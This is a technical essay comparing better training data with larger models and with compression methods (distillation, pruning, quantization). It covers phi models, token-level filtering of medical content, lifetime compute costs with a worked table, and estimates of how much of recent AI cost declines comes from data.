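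Unlike StarCoder, phi-1 was fine-tuned on exercises with the same form as HumanEval problems. WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder fine-tuned on synthetic programming tasks, scored 57.3% on HumanEval, ahead of phi-1's 50.6%. On another set of basic Python problems, phi-1 still beat WizardCoder, 55.5% to 51.8%. So fine-tuning accounts for much of the small model's advantage over StarCoder, though perhaps not all of it.

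Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. With enough of this fine-tuning, differences in how much the models had already trained for the task matter less. Newer models had seemed to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of pre-training compute, but after the adjustment, both followed the same scaling law.

This seriously challenges claims based on published models. If a developer can get the same improvement by briefly fine-tuning an older model, better pre-training text hasn't replaced any parameters. But the result concerns compute and one benchmark, and better text may still help with skills that brief fine-tuning can't teach. People who use a model without fine-tuning it also benefit from the practice it got during pre-training.

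The Enron match between the models with 82 and 124 million parameters meets this standard because Yu and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same emails. The comparison with GPT2-XL does not meet it because GPT2-XL was not fine-tuned on the emails.

### Reasoning and factual knowledge

A model can get better at arithmetic by learning a few methods from many examples, but it has to store each fact separately. Good training text should therefore make up for having fewer parameters more on reasoning tasks than on knowledge tasks.

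The phi models fit this pattern. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged that phi-1 lacks larger models' knowledge of particular programming interfaces and less common software packages. They thought this could be fixed, but did not know how much larger the model or its training set would have to be. Phi-1.5's lead over Llama 2 7B did not extend to MMLU's more factual questions. Phi-2 matched Llama 2 70B on new arithmetic problems, but at a capacity of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, the larger model has room for more than 25 times as many facts.

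Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size on Li's questions about obscure facts, which supports the same conclusion. An average over many benchmarks combines both kinds of ability, so the equivalent size it gives depends on how many of the questions require knowing facts.

### Removing a subject from the training text

If a filter removes text on a subject, training a larger model is a poor way to make up for the loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training text to test whether developers could keep models from learning dangerous skills, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, at the compute-optimal length for each size.

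One study compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens from every document. The second method needed a classifier that could judge each token in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The study used a larger language model's internal signals for medical topics to label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on the labels. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

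After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents instead had the same effect as using about 30 times less compute. If the best model size grows as the square root of compute, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was equivalent on medical text to an ordinary model with about 330 million parameters after document filtering (5.5 times fewer) and about 21 million after token filtering (84 times fewer). The 21 million figure is an extrapolation, because it is smaller than any model in the study.

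Both effects grew with model size, so adding parameters improved medical predictions less in the filtered models than in the ordinary ones. The gap between document and token filtering suggests that models learn a lot from medical passages scattered through other documents. A typical quality filter leaves many such passages in place, so it should do much less damage than deliberate removal.

The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked open questions, they used medical terms but rarely used them correctly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and did not affect scores in other sciences or in non-science subjects.

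Performance on other subjects didn't fall, which is good news for anyone who wants a specialized model. It didn't improve either, although it should have if medicine had been using up much of the models' capacity. But compute-optimal training is short by current standards, so the models may have had plenty of capacity left.

A search tool can supply some missing knowledge by adding relevant documents to the model's prompt. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues in which document filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information placed in their prompts. But retrieval only helps if the search finds the right page and the model can interpret it correctly. A small general model that lacks a museum's opening date can probably read it off a page, but one that confuses a cyst with a bacterium may misread a medical article. Larger models can use search too, so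 a fair test would give both models the same tool.

### When a narrow match is enough

Many deployed models are used for only one task. An email model that predicts the next word as well as a larger model saves the same amount of memory whether or not it can answer medical questions. The best way to test such a model is on its own task, and a company can keep testing it on new messages, which can't have appeared in the training text.

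A narrow model is safer to use if it can recognize requests outside its job. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on text with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered text, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The method a developer uses to narrow the training text can therefore matter as much as how much they narrow it.

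Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could later add back a subject that was filtered out, using a reasonable amount of compute and without retraining the model from scratch.

A benchmark can miss some of what even a single task requires. Phi-1 was built only to write Python, but its developers found that its performance dropped substantially when the instructions contained grammatical mistakes. Ordinary users would expose that weakness, but HumanEval would not, because its problem descriptions are cleanly written.

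## When is better data cheaper than a larger model or another compression method?

A small model that does its job as well as a larger one is worth making only if it costs less overall. Over a model's lifetime, the total compute is roughly

C = S + 6ND + 2NQ,

where S is the compute for selecting or writing the training text, 6ND is the training compute, and Q is the number of tokens the model reads and writes for its users. The developer pays for S and 6ND once, while 2NQ grows with every query.

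### Why heavy use favors a small model

The Chinchilla scaling law gives the best model for a training compute budget but leaves out the compute used to answer queries. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) counted both. For a given target loss, they searched for the model size and training length that use the least total compute over the model's life.

Suppose a developer plans a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss by training for longer, and it saves 17% of the total compute. The saving grows with use. To match a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, which saves 28%. With only 100 billion tokens of use, the best replacement for a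 7-billion-parameter model is only slightly smaller, at 6 billion. All of these savings come from training for longer, without improving the data.

The savings are larger in money than in compute because hardware is inefficient at generating text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assume that hardware runs at 50% of its peak speed when training a model or reading a prompt, but at only 1% when generating text. With 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.3% more compute than the model of equal quality that needs the least, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality.

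This approach requires the developer to predict demand before training starts. The calculations may also overstate how well very long training can substitute for model size. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to shorter runs predicts.

### A worked example

Under the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 400 billion ordinary tokens to reach the same loss as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion ordinary tokens. If each selected token is worth two ordinary ones, the smaller model needs only 200 billion selected tokens. A filter that keeps a tenth of its pool has to score 2 trillion tokens to produce that many.

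The table gives compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The last column assumes requests with 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, the average in Sardana and colleagues' estimates.

| Model and text | Selection | Training | Total before use | Requests until cheaper than the 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, ordinary text | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | (baseline) |
| 4 billion, ordinary text | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 830 million |
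| 4 billion, fastText filter | almost 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | None |
| 4 billion, 100-million-parameter scorer | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | None |
| 4 billion, 1-billion-parameter scorer | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 480 million |
| 4 billion, 8-billion-parameter scorer | 31.9 | 4.8 | 36.7 | 13 billion |

With the 1-billion-parameter scorer, the small model has used 1.1 × 10²¹ more operations than the larger model before the first request. It then saves 2 × (8 − 4) billion, or 8 billion, operations per token, so the totals are equal after about 137 billion tokens, or 480 million requests. With a filter that needs little compute, the small model has already used fewer operations before the first request.

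The small model breaks even after far fewer requests when we compare money instead of operations. If writing a token takes 50 times as much hardware time as the operation count suggests, a request costs as much as 10,820 tokens at training speed (70 + 50 × 215), instead of 285. The break-even point then falls from 480 million requests to about 13 million, assuming the same hourly price for training and inference hardware.

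The choice between the small model and the large one depends on the number of requests. The choice between selecting text and training the small model for longer doesn't, because both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model take the same compute to run. Selection saves 4.8 × 10²¹ training operations, so it is worthwhile if it takes less compute than that. The 8-billion-parameter scorer takes more, so it is worthwhile only if the developer can reuse its scores for other models.

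More generally, suppose that the scorer has n parameters, the filter keeps a share s of the pool, and each selected token is worth q ordinary ones. Every token kept requires 2n/s operations of scoring and saves 6N(q − 1) operations of training. Selection therefore pays for itself in a single training run when

n < 3sN(q − 1).

In the example, the scorer can have up to 1.2 billion parameters. For a 100-million-parameter model, the limit is only 30 million, so very small models need filters that use very little compute. This rule assumes that longer training on ordinary text could give the same result. If selection also frees up capacity, the small model may reach a loss that it could not reach with any amount of ordinary text, and a filter that uses more compute could be justified.

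Rewriting text can take less compute than selecting it with a model of the same size, because the rewriting model processes only the text that goes into the training set. A 1-billion-parameter model would need about 0.8 × 10²¹ operations to read and rewrite 200 billion tokens, compared with 4.0 × 10²¹ to score 2 trillion. However, generating text uses hardware less efficiently than scoring it, and the source pages may need filtering too.

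### Distillation

When a developer distills a model during pre-training, the teacher has to process all of the student's training text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, count the compute as roughly

6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The middle term is the cost of running the teacher on the student's training text, and the last is the cost of training the teacher.

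Running an 8-billion-parameter teacher alongside a 4-billion-parameter student raises the compute per training token from 24 to 40 billion operations. Distillation therefore has to make each token worth at least 1.67 ordinary ones, even when the teacher is already trained. Training the teacher for 160 billion tokens would add 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, more than the total compute for the small model with a filter that takes little compute.

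Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that the student's loss follows

L_S = L_T + g × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′.

L_T is the teacher's loss, and g depends on how that loss compares with the loss the student would reach on its own. The teacher's size and training length affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Improving the teacher helps up to a point, after which its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate and the student gets worse. This is called the capacity gap.

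According to this law, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough text and compute, ordinary training always catches up, and sooner for smaller students. Distillation therefore brings a model closer to the limit for its size without lowering that limit, as data selection does in the effective-token formula.

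Distillation can add to the benefit of selected text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens of the filtered FineWeb-Edu collection. The best 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's perplexity by 4.3%, from 12.2 to about 11.7, but running that teacher brought the total compute to 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. Ordinary training on 100 billion tokens took 1.0 × 10²¹ operations and gave a perplexity of 11.2, so longer training was the better choice as long as there was enough text.

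Even a weak teacher improved the student. One with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3% in relative terms. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised it by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion parameters raised it by 2.8%. But the same-size teacher was still more accurate than its student, so anyone who had that teacher could use it instead.

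### Pruning

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pruning with training a small model from scratch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, removed half of its parameters, and trained the remainder on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models with the pruned model's shape from scratch, on either those 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

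| What they removed | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Width (Minitron) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Width (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Layers and width (Sheared LLaMA) | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

If the large model already exists, pruning requires about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations of extra training, a fifth of what training from scratch on 250 billion tokens would take, and the results are similar. If the developer has to train the large model first, the total is about 1.1 × 10²², compared with 0.7 × 10²² for that run from scratch. The best model trained from scratch in one of the smaller dense shapes scored 67.5%, higher than any model pruned by removing whole layers or reducing width.

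Removing individual weights gave the most accurate pruned model, but it doesn't make a model run faster on ordinary hardware. Some Nvidia chips can take advantage of a regular pattern that keeps two of every four weights, but this pattern preserved slightly less accuracy. Pruning suits moderate reductions better than extreme ones, because its advantage shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more weights and had almost vanished at 81%.

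Pruning may damage reasoning more than average scores show. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a public 4-billion-parameter Minitron model. Its developers had removed half the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, then distilled the smaller model on about 94 billion tokens. The smaller model kept 49% of the original's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, and 34% on MBPP+, a programming test. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so pruning may not explain the entire loss.

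### Quantization and combined recipes

Quantization is the easiest compression method to apply to a finished model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter and 8 GB at one byte, the same as a 4-billion-parameter model at two bytes. Because reading the model from memory limits generation speed, the two 8 GB models would generate text at similar speeds. Anyone who already has the larger model should probably try quantization before paying for a new pre-training run.

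Quantizing the smaller model as well reduces it to 4 GB, so the saving from better data remains. A fair comparison should therefore use quantized versions of both models. Sardana and colleagues' cost estimates already assume one-byte parameters during inference.

| Method | Existing model required | Main extra cost | Works with selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | None, apart from any scorer | Scoring the pool | (is the selection itself) |
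| Distillation | A teacher, usually larger | Running the teacher on all the training text | Yes |
| Pruning | A larger model | Further training | Yes, in both rounds of training |
| Quantization | Any finished model | Converting the parameters | Yes |

Commercial developers combine several of these methods. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral AI made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters from one with 24 billion. The company pruned the original model to 14 billion parameters and trained the pruned model by distillation. It then pruned that model to make the 8-billion-parameter one, and pruned again to make the smallest, using the original model as the teacher at every stage.

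| Test | 24 billion (original) | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 81.0% | 79.4% | 76.1% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 79.3% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 59.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

The smallest model lost 20 points on TriviaQA, which fits the earlier evidence that facts take up parameters. All three models beat the original on MATH, so the process must have added something beyond what it preserved from the original. Newer training text is a likely cause, but Mistral AI did not report a test that isolates its effect.

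Mistral AI's 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Qwen 3 8B but was trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the Qwen 3 family. Even with 3 trillion tokens, training the model and running its teacher would take about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of the 1.7 × 10²⁴ needed to train a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens. This estimate excludes the computation used to make the 24- and 14-billion-parameter models, which Mistral AI can justify by also using those models as products.

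### How much of the recent fall in cost comes from data?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. It fell fastest soon after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

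The estimate does not separate the causes of the fall in price. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall may reflect shrinking profit margins. Computing became cheaper only a sixth as fast, or roughly 1.5-fold a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both influences by looking only at open models, which many companies can offer, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left about a 3-fold improvement a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in 2026. That figure still combines the effects of better data with those of better architecture, post-training and distillation.

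*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the source of the 12-fold saving in compute from newer public training sets, is the clearest attempt to separate the effects of data and architecture. The researchers also tested model designs and training methods from the same years. At the same budget of 10¹⁹ operations, newer models reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of only 3.7.

If the gains from better data and better models were independent, using both would give a 44-fold improvement, but the reported joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Data accounts for more than half of this joint gain, but its exact share depends on which change comes first. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 92% if the data improves first and 52% if the models do.

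The researchers also warn that the result may not hold for large models. Many changes in model design made larger training runs possible, a benefit that small runs can't measure. Different benchmarks, such as programming tests, might also have favored other training sets.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much more of the progress to architecture. It credits 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that language models use now. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla finding about balancing parameters and tokens. But the paper did not measure improvements in data, and the switch to transformers began before 2019, so its result doesn't directly contradict the other experiment. It also extrapolates from runs of at most 10¹⁸ operations to 10²³.

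Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that core training methods barely changed between 2022 and 2024 while data improved a lot. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds this argument plausible but doubts that the numbers fully support it, because some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic text. Epoch AI guesses that better software of all kinds, including data, reduces the training compute needed for a given ability about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

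All of these figures for software progress except Gundlach and colleagues' are about training, while the 13-fold annual fall is in the cost of using models. In the experiment with public training sets, better data reduced training compute by a factor of 1.51 a year. If developers split that saving evenly between fewer parameters and fewer training tokens, models would shrink by a factor of about 1.23 a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is only about 8% of the 13-fold fall.

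Data could contribute considerably more than this, since the experiment left out synthetic text, private data and everything after pre-training. The researchers believe that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Developers spend heavily on practice problems, which are arguably data too, but Epoch AI notes that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.
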